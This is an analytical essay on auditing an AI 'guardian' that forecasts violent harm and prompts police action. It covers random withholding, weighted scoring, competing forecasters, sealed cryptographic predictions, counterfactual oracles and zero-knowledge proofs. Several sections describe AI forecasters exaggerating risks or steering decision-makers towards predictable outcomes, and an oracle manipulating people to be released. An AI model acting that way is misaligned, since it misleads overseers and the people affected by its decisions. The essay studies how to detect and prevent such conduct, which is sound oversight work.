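The lottery works only if the auditors also weight the scores. Suppose the operator follows its rule 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, but the auditors leave the scores unweighted. The honest guardian then expects a Brier score of about 0.046 and the exaggerating one about 0.012. Lower is better, so the guardian still gains by lying. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the division by probability from a much more general theorem about truthful reporting, so it is not specific to the Brier score.

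Large weights make the score noisy. Suppose the guardian states a 10% chance of harm for each of a thousand alerts, the true rate without action is 2%, and the auditors withhold action on 50. The exaggeration adds an expected 0.08² × 1,000 = 6.4 points to the guardian's weighted score for the year. But each harm among the 50 adds 16 points, because it raises the Brier score for that case from 0.01 to 0.81 and each withheld case counts 20 times. One harm more or fewer can therefore change the score by more than a year of exaggeration does. The problem gets worse as withholding becomes rarer. Chen and colleagues proved that the largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability of an option approaches zero.

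The auditors also have to know the actual probability of withholding. If police officers quietly ignore the lottery in the cases that frighten them most, the true chance of withholding is lower than 5%, the weights are wrong, and the remaining untreated cases are milder than average. The guardian should enter both forecasts before the draw, and someone else should make the draw and record what the police then did.

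Boeken and colleagues offer a score that does not need the probabilities. It compares the forecast for a group of similar alerts with the observed rate and subtracts an estimate of the part due to chance. If one harm occurs in 50 withheld cases, a guardian that forecast 10% gets

(0.02 − 0.10)² − (0.02 × 0.98) / 49 = 0.0060

while one that forecast 2% gets −0.0004. Because this score removes the unavoidable uncertainty, the guardian gains nothing by steering the operator towards predictable outcomes. It still needs at least two observed cases for each option, so it does not remove the need to withhold.

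### Withholding action on fifty alerts

In the earlier example, each of the thousand alerts has a no-action forecast of 10%, and harm follows 2% of the time when the guardian acts. The auditors draw 50 of these alerts at random. The guardian holds back on those 50 and acts on the other 950.

| True no-action rate | Expected harms among the 50 if the guardian acts | Expected harms among the 50 if it holds back | Chance of seeing at most one harm if it holds back |
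|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 5 | 3% |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.5 | 91% |

If at most one harm occurs, the auditors can reject the 10% claim, with a 3% chance of rejecting it wrongly if it is true. If the true rate is 2%, they have a 74% chance of detecting the exaggeration. The result would also let the auditors estimate r0, the rate of harm without action, and use it to calculate limits on how many interventions were needed.

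If the guardian's forecast is correct, withholding intervention means that about four people suffer a harm the police would have prevented. If the true rate is 2%, withholding causes no extra harm on average, and if it is 1%, withholding slightly reduces harm. Doubling the number of withheld cases to 100 would raise the chance of detecting the exaggeration from 74% to 95%, if the auditors reject the forecast when four or fewer harms occur. It would also double the extra harm if the forecast is correct.

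Auditors can reduce that harm without weakening the original test. Once a second harm occurs, the total can no longer be "at most one", so they can end the lottery and let the guardian act on any withheld cases still open. If the true rate is 10%, this cuts the expected harms in withheld cases from five to about two, and the extra harm from four to fewer than two. They lose precision, though. They will know that the test has not refuted the guardian's claim, but two harms in about two dozen cases would fit a true rate of 5% almost as well as one of 10%.

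### May auditors withhold protection?

Medical researchers routinely withhold treatments from randomly chosen patients, and they usually justify this by equipoise. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued that a doctor with a hunch about which treatment is better may still enrol patients in a trial, as long as the expert community is divided on the question. By this standard, a guardian's confidence in its own forecast does not rule out withholding an intervention, because experts disagree about how accurate such forecasts are.

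Equipoise is easiest to defend when the intervention itself may do harm. In the study by Emanuel and colleagues, hospitalisation did the "judgment call" patients more harm than good, so releasing some of them at random would have protected them on average. In the early 1980s, police in Minneapolis used a random sequence to decide whether to arrest the suspect in a minor domestic assault, send him away for some hours or offer advice. The arrested men reoffended least, but later experiments in other cities gave conflicting results, and in some, arrest seemed to make violence more likely. The Minneapolis experiment excluded cases with severe injuries, where few people would have accepted random assignment.

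The polio vaccine trial of 1954 is a closer parallel for rare harms. In the randomised part of the trial, about 200,000 American children received Jonas Salk's vaccine and about as many received a placebo. Paralytic polio developed in 33 of the vaccinated children and 115 of those given the placebo. If all of them had received the vaccine, there would have been around 80 fewer cases. But nobody knew beforehand that the vaccine worked, and the result supported vaccinating everyone else.

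Those children's parents had agreed to the trial, but the likely victims of a withheld alert have not. They usually can't be asked, because asking would warn them, and a warning is itself an intervention. The suspect can't consent either, since telling him about the study would reveal that he is under suspicion. A city could vote for a lottery in advance and publish the rules, which would give the lottery some democratic authority. But a woman whose former husband has threatened to kill her could reasonably reply that her neighbours had no right to vote away her protection. Where an alert names a particular victim, the case against withholding it seems decisive to me unless there is serious doubt that the intervention helps.

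Equipoise also ends once there is strong evidence that an intervention works. In 1994, a trial showed that the drug zidovudine cut mother-to-baby transmission of HIV from about 25% to 8%. When researchers later gave placebos to pregnant women in poorer countries to test cheaper regimens, critics called the trials unethical because a proven protection existed. Defenders replied that the women would not have received the drug anyway. If five or six of a guardian's 50 withheld alerts ended in harm in one year, that would be strong evidence that intervention works on alerts of that kind, and repeating the lottery on them the next year would be hard to defend.

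The defenders' reply applies better where protection is scarce. In 1947, Britain had too little streptomycin for all its tuberculosis patients, which made it easier to justify a trial that assigned the drug at random. If the police can make only 950 visits for a thousand alerts, 50 people will go unvisited whatever the auditors do. Choosing those 50 at random adds only the harm that a better way of choosing them would have prevented.

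The balance also depends on how harsh the intervention is. Suppose the auditors consider a 10% rate and a 2% rate equally likely. With early stopping, they accept on average less than one extra harm in exchange for a 37% chance of discovering that a thousand interventions a year do no net good. Many people would refuse that exchange if the interventions are polite visits and the harm is murder, but if the interventions are year-long detentions, refusing it risks imprisoning a thousand people every year for no net good. The test also has a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. Closing a programme that works would lead to 80 more harms a year, so a bad result should lead to a second test before anyone shuts the guardian down.

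### Why the method fails for catastrophes

If the guardian holds back once on a threat with a 1% chance of killing everyone in a city of a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. No plausible gain in knowledge justifies that, and auditors would learn little from a single case, since testing a claimed 1% chance takes about 300 cases.

Lowering the chance of withholding does not solve the problem. At one in a million, the expected loss falls to 0.01 lives per alert. In theory the guardian still has an incentive not to exaggerate, because a withheld case would count a million times. But a guardian with a thousand such alerts a year would face one withheld case every thousand years on average, so the auditors would have no evidence. They also have no way to impose a penalty a million times worse than an ordinary bad score. They can retrain or retire a system, but if the penalty is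 capped there, the guardian would again risk little by exaggerating.

The guardian must also believe that the lottery's result will be followed. In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to risk options known to be bad may not be credible. A capable system would expect any government to intervene against a suspected nuclear attack, whatever the result of the draw. It would treat the chance of no action as zero, and the proof about the two guardians would apply again.

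### Cheaper variants

The auditors could withhold intervention at random only in cases near the threshold for acting. If the operator has set the threshold by comparing expected losses, acting and holding back are about equally good there, so the lottery adds almost no expected loss. It also improves on comparing alerts just above the threshold with alerts just below it, because the cases acted on and the cases withheld have the same forecasts. But it no longer tests high forecasts, and a guardian could avoid the test by raising a forecast from 5% to 15%. A sliding scale would make this harder. The chance of withholding might be 50% at a forecast of 5%, 5% at 10% and 1% at 40%, with each withheld case weighted by the inverse of that chance (2, 20 and 100). The 2014 paper lets the decision-maker set the probabilities after seeing the forecasts, as long as none is zero and the weights match.

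Randomising the strength of the intervention is easier to accept. Half the people might get a visit and the other half a telephone call. This shows whether visits work better than calls, which may be all the police need to know before giving up the harsher measure. It doesn't show how often harm would follow if the police did nothing. If harm follows 2% of the time in both groups, visits and calls may both prevent four fifths of the harm, or neither may prevent any.

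A random delay includes a short period without action. Suppose the guardian waits a week before acting on 500 of the thousand alerts, and the 10% risk is spread evenly over 90 days. About four harms should then occur during the delays, compared with fewer than one if the true 90-day rate is 2%. This is nearly as informative as withholding action on 50 alerts for the full 90 days, but it allows nearly as many harms, because the harms are the evidence. Delay spreads the risk over more people without reducing it much. It also measures risk only during the first week. If a plotter needs a month to prepare, a week's delay is safe but gives no evidence of whether he would have attacked.

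In the last variant, the police watch the person closely but step in only at a late stage, for example when he sets out with a weapon. If they stop four out of five attacks in time, the expected harms among the 50 fall from five to one even when the guardian's forecast is right. The auditors then mostly measure how many people reach the late stage. Some of those people might have turned back, so the result can refute a 10% forecast but cannot confirm it. If 10% of the 50 would have attacked, the chance that none of them would set out is at most about 0.5%.

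That inference requires the surveillance to be secret, since a man who notices he is being watched may change his plans. Close surveillance is also expensive and intrusive, and for some people it would be worse than the visit it replaces. The method also works only when the last step before the harm is visible, and an attacker who uses a car or a kitchen knife may give the police no warning.

### Can competing forecasters replace the lottery?

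The limit that Othman and Sandholm found still applies. Della Penna's *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists the known ways around it, including randomising, scoring a stand-in outcome that does not depend on the decision, compensating forecasters and making them compete.

Another possibility is to stop asking for forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that a company choosing between solar and wind power can offer an expert a share of the profit and ask only for a recommendation. The expert then wants the company to choose well, so no lottery is necessary. A guardian could similarly earn a reward that falls with every harm and every intrusion, but someone would first have to decide how many police visits are as bad as one murder. The auditors would also get no tested no-action forecast, so they would have to trust the reward to produce good decisions. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a small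 accuracy bonus that makes the forecast for the chosen option honest, but when the guardian acts, the bonus applies to the action forecast and not to the no-action forecast.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has two or more forecasters compete. Each predicts what will happen under every option and is scored on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. If a guardian steers the operator towards a more predictable outcome, its rivals' forecasts also become more accurate, so its score does not improve.

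Suppose two guardians both know that the man has a 5% risk if left alone and a 1% risk if visited. The operator judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, which Hudson calls an optimistic rule. If the first guardian states 10% and the second honestly states 5%, the operator believes the 5% and leaves the man alone. The auditors can then score both no-action forecasts. The first guardian expects a Brier score of 0.0500 and the second 0.0475, so the liar loses by 0.0025. If both state 10%, the police visit and neither gains, but either guardian could do better by switching to the truth.

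Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report (an equilibrium), the operator chooses, without randomizing, the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum competition can achieve this.

The guarantee covers the decision and the forecast for the chosen option, but not the forecasts for the other options. Suppose that a man's true risk without action is 40% and both guardians forecast 60%. The police visit him, which is the right decision. The no-action forecasts would be tested only if one guardian gave a figure below the 10% threshold. That guardian would lose the contest, because its forecast would be more than 30 points from the truth and its rival's only 20, so the exaggeration would persist. If a guardian forecast 90%, its rival could win by forecasting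 9%, but the operator would then leave a man with a 40% risk alone. Competition therefore limits exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, and an operator that counts harms averted could still overstate its success by half.

The operator can close this gap by always picking an option on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one. Honesty about every option is then strictly best, and in equilibrium the forecasters never disagree. But Hudson points out that the slightest error in a forecast would make the operator's choice essentially random. He also shows that, with competing forecasters, the operator can choose at random among only the options it could accept. This strictly rewards honesty about those options, even though catastrophic options are never chosen. When a guardian suspects a bomb plot, however, the excluded option is doing nothing, and the forecast for that option is the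 one the auditors want to check.

These results assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one guardian knows more than its rival about what happens after police visits, its lead is larger when the police visit, so it again has a reason to exaggerate. Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to future work. In Hudson's experiments, which used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and their forecasts for the full set of actions became less accurate. Models trained to compete did not learn to steer, and competitive training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it.

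Two copies of one model would satisfy the assumption of equal information better than two rival products, but they would also share their mistakes. If both estimate the risk at 10% when it is 2%, they will not disagree, and the police will visit all thousand people. Competition can discourage a guardian from misreporting its estimate, but correcting a mistaken estimate requires seeing what happens when nobody intervenes. Guardians built by different companies from different data would at least disagree more often, and auditors could withhold a small number of alerts at random, mainly where the guardians disagree. If one guardian estimates 10% and another 2%, withholding fifty alerts would probably show which estimate is closer, but only for the kind of alert on which they differ.

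## What do sealed predictions add?

An operator that keeps its own forecast register could backdate a forecast, or change 10% to 30% after a week of poor results. Publishing every entry immediately would prevent this, but it would also warn the suspect and tell his neighbours that he may commit murder. Sealing lets the operator commit publicly to a forecast without revealing it.

A cryptographic commitment can seal a prediction. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) compares such a commitment to a sealed document held by a third party. Nobody can read the contents early or swap them later.

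### Sealing one forecast

1. The guardian writes the register entry, including both forecasts, to a file.
2. It adds a long random string.
3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public formula that turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single digit gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one.
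4. Someone outside the operator's control publishes the fingerprint with the date and time.
5. On a date fixed in advance, the operator releases the file, and anyone can run the formula and check that the fingerprints match.

The random string is needed because forecasts are easy to guess. Without it, a journalist who knew the format of the entries and suspected that one concerned a particular man could have a computer try all 10,201 pairs of whole percentages for the two forecasts and see which pair produced the published fingerprint.

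The timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain time. To show that the forecast came before the intervention, auditors also need a reliable record of when the intervention happened, such as the police force's own log.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) sealed real forecasts this way in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They posted the fingerprints of three forecasts about financial bubbles on a public archive that dates every version, and added a fourth in December. Because of doubts about the security of MD5, an older hash function, they also published SHA-2 fingerprints. In May 2010 they opened all four files. Brazil's share index and the gold price had changed course within the forecast periods. A European bond index had done so just before its forecast was made public, and cotton had not clearly changed course. The forecasts in a third round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*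 (2010), were due to be opened in May 2011.

Sornette and his team did not define in advance what would count as a success in their experiment, so readers had to rely on the team's own judgement of whether a price had changed course. To avoid this problem, a guardian should seal the exact event, the deadline and the scoring rule along with its numerical prediction.

### Sealing all the forecasts together

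A guardian that can seal any number of files can cheat without breaking the cryptography. It could seal one file that gives a man a 90% risk and another that gives him 1%, then open only the one that turned out better. Sornette and colleagues addressed this by putting all their fingerprints on one public list and promising to open every file on it. Readers still had to trust that there was no second list.

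The operator can combine the fingerprints for a thousand alerts in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, remains after ten rounds. Changing any digit of any entry would change the root, so publishing the root commits the operator to the whole set. The operator can later show that an entry was in the set by releasing it with the ten neighbouring fingerprints on its path to the root, while the other 999 entries stay sealed.

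The tree alone doesn't rule out contradictory forecasts, since both could be in it. The auditors also need rules:

- Each alert has one numbered place in the tree.
- The operator publishes a single series of roots, with a new root before each intervention, and every new tree keeps the earlier entries in their places.
- The police accept no request without an entry number.
- The auditors eventually open every entry, so they would notice two alerts about the same man.

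A guardian that has sealed both 90% and 1% then has to show both.

All this takes very little computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports using a Merkle tree to seal a much larger record, the intermediate values of a language model's calculation. Sealing the record took 5.8 milliseconds, and preparing the proof for one entry took 0.007 milliseconds.

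The operator could still seal gibberish or claim to have lost the file. Kroll and colleagues point out that everyone would then know the operator had misbehaved, though not how. They add that an oversight body could assume the worst about the missing contents. In a scored register, that would mean giving any forecast the operator fails to open a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, so that hiding a bad forecast would never improve the score.

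### Opening the seal

Auditors may not want to depend on the operator to open the files. In 1996, the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a file so that opening it takes a long chain of calculations. Each calculation depends on the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't shorten the delay. But the delay is hard to set. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to last about 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019.

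A simpler method is to split the key among five institutions, any three of which can open the file on the agreed date. They can also agree to wait if the plot is still active, whereas a time lock opens regardless. But three of them could conspire to open it early.

Some files should never become public, such as those that would expose an informant or explain how to make a pathogen. A closed panel could open these, check them against the published fingerprints and release only the totals. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* presents a similar system for secret surveillance orders in the United States. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to what they did and prove that their actions were consistent without revealing them. They then compute joint statistics without showing one another their records.

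### Whose forecast is sealed?

If the guardian seals its own forecasts, opening them later proves that it put a man's risk without intervention at 10% before it called the police. Auditors still can't score that forecast after the visit, just as they couldn't if it had been in an open register. Sealing does make the outcome data fairer, because an official deciding whether a fight outside a pub counts as the predicted harm won't be influenced by knowing that the guardian gave the man a 40% risk.

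Auditors could also give the same case files to a second forecaster, built by another company, and seal its answers so that nobody can act on them. This removes the incentive to exaggerate described in the previous section, because the second forecaster can't cause a police visit by giving a higher estimate.

The value of a second forecaster's sealed predictions depends heavily on what the auditors ask it. If they ask whether a man will attack someone within 90 days, they can score every answer. But a good forecaster will take into account that the guardian usually sends the police, and may answer 2%, which is in effect a forecast of what the guardian will do. If they ask how likely an attack is when no one acts, the right answer may be 10%, but they can score it only if the guardian leaves the man alone. If the guardian acts on all thousand alerts, the auditors can't score any of these answers,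 so they can't tell whether the forecaster is accurate.

The cases a guardian or its reviewers choose to leave alone can also mislead auditors. In the earlier example, reviewers overruled 200 of the thousand alerts, and 1% of those 200 ended in harm. The rate of harm without intervention across all thousand could still have been 10%. If auditors scored a second forecaster only on the 200, it would look perfectly calibrated by predicting 1% every time, and it would wrongly contradict a guardian that predicted 10%.

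Deliberately withholding interventions solves this, because the untreated cases are chosen at random. If the guardian doesn't act on 50 of its alerts, auditors can fairly score 50 of the second forecaster's thousand no-action forecasts. They could score ten sealed forecasters on the same 50 cases without leaving anyone else unprotected, which may be the best reason to have sealed forecasters.

### The counterfactual oracle

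Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, combine sealing and random withholding in a single system. An oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions. They worried that a very intelligent one might word its answers to manipulate people into releasing it.

Their "counterfactual oracle" occasionally has its answer erased, at random. When this happens, no person ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

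I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The answer can earn a reward only when nobody reads it, so the best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it. For a guardian, F would be 1 if the man attacks someone and 0 if he doesn't. As long as nobody intervenes without the guardian's warning, the best answer is exactly the no-action forecast.

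The oracle gains nothing by exaggerating, because a frightening answer can lead to a police visit only when the oracle's reward is zero whatever it answers. The auditors don't need to weight the scores, because the chance of erasure doesn't depend on the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6, and was predicted to make 6, therefore made 7.8. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the predictions people read, because reading them changed the profits.

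An error of this kind can mean that the guardian succeeded. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that warnings about risks should become self-negating prophecies. If a guardian accurately forecasts a 10% risk of harm without intervention, and only 2% of the people it warns about go on to cause harm, the difference is the harm it averted. An auditor who compared the 10% directly with the 2% would penalise the guardian for preventing harm.

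Under this design, nobody may put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. This condition matters when several guardians cover the same city. If two guardians each had 5% of their warnings erased independently, both would be silent on only 0.25% of shared alerts, so their operators would need to use the same random draw to select which warnings to erase.

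Erasing a warning leaves the person at risk as unprotected as withholding it in any other way. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which warnings are erased only in the hypothetical world the AI uses for planning. This avoids the danger, but nobody then observes what happens when a warning goes unread, so auditors have nothing to compare the forecast with.

### A sealed warning that could have saved someone

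Suppose the guardian puts a man's risk at 1% and leaves him alone, while the second forecaster seals a forecast of 60%. The man then kills two people. When the auditors open the file, the victims' families learn that an accurate warning had been stored on a server for weeks.

After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia sued OpenAI for not warning the police about conversations the company had already flagged. The operator of a sealed forecaster could say that nobody had read the forecaster's warning, but only because the operator had chosen to seal it. Sornette and colleagues delayed publication partly to avoid issues of "liability, ethics and speculation". Their delay was cautious, since a public warning about a bubble could move the market. But an operator that seals forecasts of murders exposes itself to liability by not warning anyone.

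The best argument for sealing the predictions is that nobody yet knows whether the second forecaster is any good. Acting on all its warnings would mean sending the police to many people on the basis of untested forecasts. This argument weakens as evidence about the forecaster's accuracy accumulates, so the auditors should not keep the predictions sealed longer than they need to.

Suppose the guardian leaves 10,000 near-alerts alone in a year, estimating a 1% risk for each, and the second forecaster seals a 10% forecast for 500 of them. If the second forecaster is right, 50 of the 500 cases will end in harm, and police visits would have cut that to 10. Keeping the forecasts sealed for the whole year would then allow 40 harms that the visits would have prevented.

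The auditors could instead open the first three months' forecasts as soon as their 90-day deadlines have passed, when complete results would be available for about 125 cases. They should expect 12 or 13 harms among those cases if the second forecaster is right and one or two if the guardian is, a difference large enough to almost always tell which is right. Stopping then would limit the total to about 20 harms.

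An automatic exception could alert a person whenever the second forecaster states a risk above 50%. High forecasts would then lead to visits again, which would restore the incentive to exaggerate, and the auditors could no longer see what happens in those cases when nobody acts. Many people would accept that loss to avoid ignoring a 60% warning, but the auditors should then treat the forecaster as untested above 50%.

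Running the second forecaster on old cases puts nobody at risk. Its builder would have to freeze the model and its training data before the outcomes were known. The test can still mislead if people who plan attacks have since changed their methods.

### Proving that the guardian followed its rule

Sealing a forecast doesn't show how the guardian arrived at it. An operator that wanted a visit could seal a forecast of 10% regardless of what the model had calculated. Publishing the model and the case file would show how the forecast was made, but it would also expose private information and help plotters avoid detection.

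Kroll and colleagues propose separate commitments to the decision rule, the information about the case and the decision. The operator then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed information, gives the committed decision, without revealing the hidden data. If every decision refers to the same committed rule, outsiders can also see that the operator didn't invent a special rule for one person. The operator could also prove that the decision would have been the same if the person's gender were different.

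The same tools can protect the lottery that decides when to deliberately withhold an intervention. An operator that controlled the draw could repeat it until no frightening case was selected. Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating random choices from several sources, including a secret number committed long in advance, a random number from a trusted third party and an identifier the operator can't change, such as a case number. The operator should also commit to the order of the cases so that it can't rearrange them to get the results it wants.

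When the article appeared, nobody could have done this for a large AI model. Proving is slow because the prover must account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and because proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text). *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a system designed for the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 but benchmarks only parts of it. One matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or about 57 hours.

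Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system that proves an entire reply, including the random choices made in generating it, and compares the system with FlashProve.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving speed | Hides the model's weights? |
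|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| ZK-DeepSeek, November 2025 | 671 billion | 57 hours for one matrix multiplication | Yes |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 401 billion | about 111 tokens per second | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |

These proofs still take far longer than the calculations they check. Sable's take 41 to 50 times as long, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. *Beyond Training* (2026), published two months before both systems, found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered such proofs and judged the cost far too high for commercial use with the largest models.

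A guardian needs far fewer proofs than a chatbot company. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving a thousand alerts a year would cost $64 if the case files were that short and a 32-billion-parameter model were good enough. Proving that the guardian had also applied its rule to the millions of people it didn't flag would cost much more.

Both new systems have limits that matter for an audit. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. If the guardian reasons for a page and then writes "10%", such a proof could confirm that number even if someone had tampered with the reasoning. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, but about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Both systems also prove the output of a whole-number version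 of the model. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time, so the guardian would have to make its real decisions with the whole-number version.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar proofs to test a secret model. The developer commits to the model before the auditors choose the test questions, so the developer can't adjust it to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score. Liang and colleagues measured each main operation separately and estimate that proving them all takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. Auditors could use this method to score a guardian on untreated cases of their choice without seeing its weights, but they would still have to make sure that the outcomes weren't in its training data.

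Applying a rule consistently doesn't make it good policy, as Kroll and colleagues say. In a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. If the police have searched one neighbourhood more than others for years, they will have more records on its residents, and a guardian that applies the same rule to everyone can still rate those residents as more dangerous.

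Suppose the guardian with the thousand alerts adopted all these measures. Every fingerprint would match, every timestamp would precede the police visit, and every proof would confirm that the committed model had produced the 10% forecast from the committed file. These checks would pass whether the true no-action rate was 10%, 2% or 1%.

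## Can anyone estimate what would have happened without the intervention?

Even when no one is allowed to leave a threat alone to see what happens, auditors can still try to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They have a good chance of succeeding if the harm depends on mechanics, but are much less likely to succeed if it depends on what a person would have decided to do. For example, a car's speed and braking distance leave little doubt about whether it would have stopped in time.

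### Replaying a near miss

When Waymo tested its self-driving cars in Arizona, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over at any moment. Each takeover poses the guardian's problem on a small scale, because nobody saw what the car would have done if the operator had left it alone. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how the company works this out:

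1. Engineers take the car's position, speed and sensor data from the moment of the takeover, feed them to the same version of the software that was driving, and calculate where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. They compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else on the road. If the paths never overlap, they count no contact.
3. If the paths do overlap, they replace the other person's recorded movements with those of a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.
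4. If the two still collide, they estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hits.

The third step matters because other people react to the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator, who can see that she isn't going to cross, takes over and drives on. The driver behind never has to brake. If the engineers replayed that driver's movements in a simulation without the takeover, he would hit the slowing car, which a real driver would probably have avoided.

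The data cover 6.1 million miles with an operator and 65,000 without one. The cars had 20 real contacts with vehicles or people. According to the simulations, 27 more would have happened if the operators had not taken over. By this estimate, the operators cut the number of contacts from 47 to 20. (Schwall and colleagues list 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because they count two of the real ones as simulated. In those two, the operator had already taken over and the simulated impact was worse.) Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag, and five of those eight were simulated.

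More than 99.9% of takeovers prevented no contact. Most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, and a needless one has almost no downside, so a guardian with that record may not be intervening too often, even though it would appear to be.

Even here, the weak point is predicting how people would have behaved. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stops in its lane and the other driver hits it at 29 mph, but only because the engineers assumed he was too impaired or tired to swerve. Their model also gives a single fixed response to each situation, although real drivers' reaction times vary. They use the model only where the recorded paths overlap, so they could miss a driver who would have panicked and swerved into the car. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

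According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses closed-course tests to check its simulation's assumptions and doesn't consider simulation alone enough to judge whether a car is ready. The 65,000 miles driven without an operator allowed a first check on real roads. They included one contact, when another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car. The other 46 contacts, actual and simulated, imply a rate of about one every 133,000 miles, or 0.5 in 65,000 miles. One contact fits this prediction, but it would also fit a rate several times higher. Waymo has since run a taxi service without operators for well over 100 million miles, so it can now count real crashes.

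A guardian's auditors can use physical tests for part of a case. If the police seize a home-made bomb, engineers can build copies and see how many go off. If only one in twenty does, and the man had no other weapon and no way to improve the design, the risk was at most 5%, so a 10% forecast was too high whatever he intended. But if every copy explodes, the tests don't show whether he would have used the bomb. Waymo's simulations cover a few seconds, in which a driver can do little but brake or swerve, while a guardian's forecast may cover 90 days, in which a man can change his mind many times.

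### Games that can be replayed

Intelligence analysts who review a failure often conclude that a different decision would have prevented it. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to find out how to make such judgements more accurate. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that little research had measured their accuracy. Since nobody can rerun real history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, which researchers can rerun.

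Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* gives the fullest account of the first round. In one simulation, computer-controlled empires competed in the strategy game *Civilization V*. Forecasters received a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca had become the leading power, and had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could measure the river's average effect by replaying the game with and without it.

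Before reading the report, Ezra Karger, one of the forecasters, counted how often each outcome occurred in the 50 games his team had been allowed to run. Each game had six empires, so he had 300 histories to count. A guardian's auditors can't do this unless they have cases in which the guardian didn't intervene.

Karger's team of superforecasters came first, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students taking an intelligence studies course. A team from the contractor Raytheon BBN scored 0.37 standard deviations above the students. Raytheon had recruited members of the public in Dayton, Ohio, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and taught them a structured method. A third team, from Charles River Analytics, did about as well as the students. These scores are relative, so they show that some people make better estimates than others, but not that anyone's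 estimates were accurate enough to use in judging a police raid.

In the hardest simulation, an invented epidemic, forecasters saw data from one county of an island and had to estimate what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. Epidemiologists who tried the same task knew the type of model behind the simulation but were still "way off", according to the psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers. This is a reason for inquiry boards to be cautious about relying on expert testimony.

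The programme's publications are more modest. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes a five-stage method that the Charles River team adapted to five sets of challenges. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), teams of three spent 12 hours each on 18 questions about a simulated game. The paper compares ten ways of combining the members' answers. Including each member's earlier estimates as well as the final ones reduced the error most, by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about what actually happened in the game increased the error by 0.0019.

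These differences are tiny, but the last one is relevant to whether people with good forecasting records also make good no-action forecasts. In this experiment, accuracy about what happened did not help identify who best judged what would have happened.

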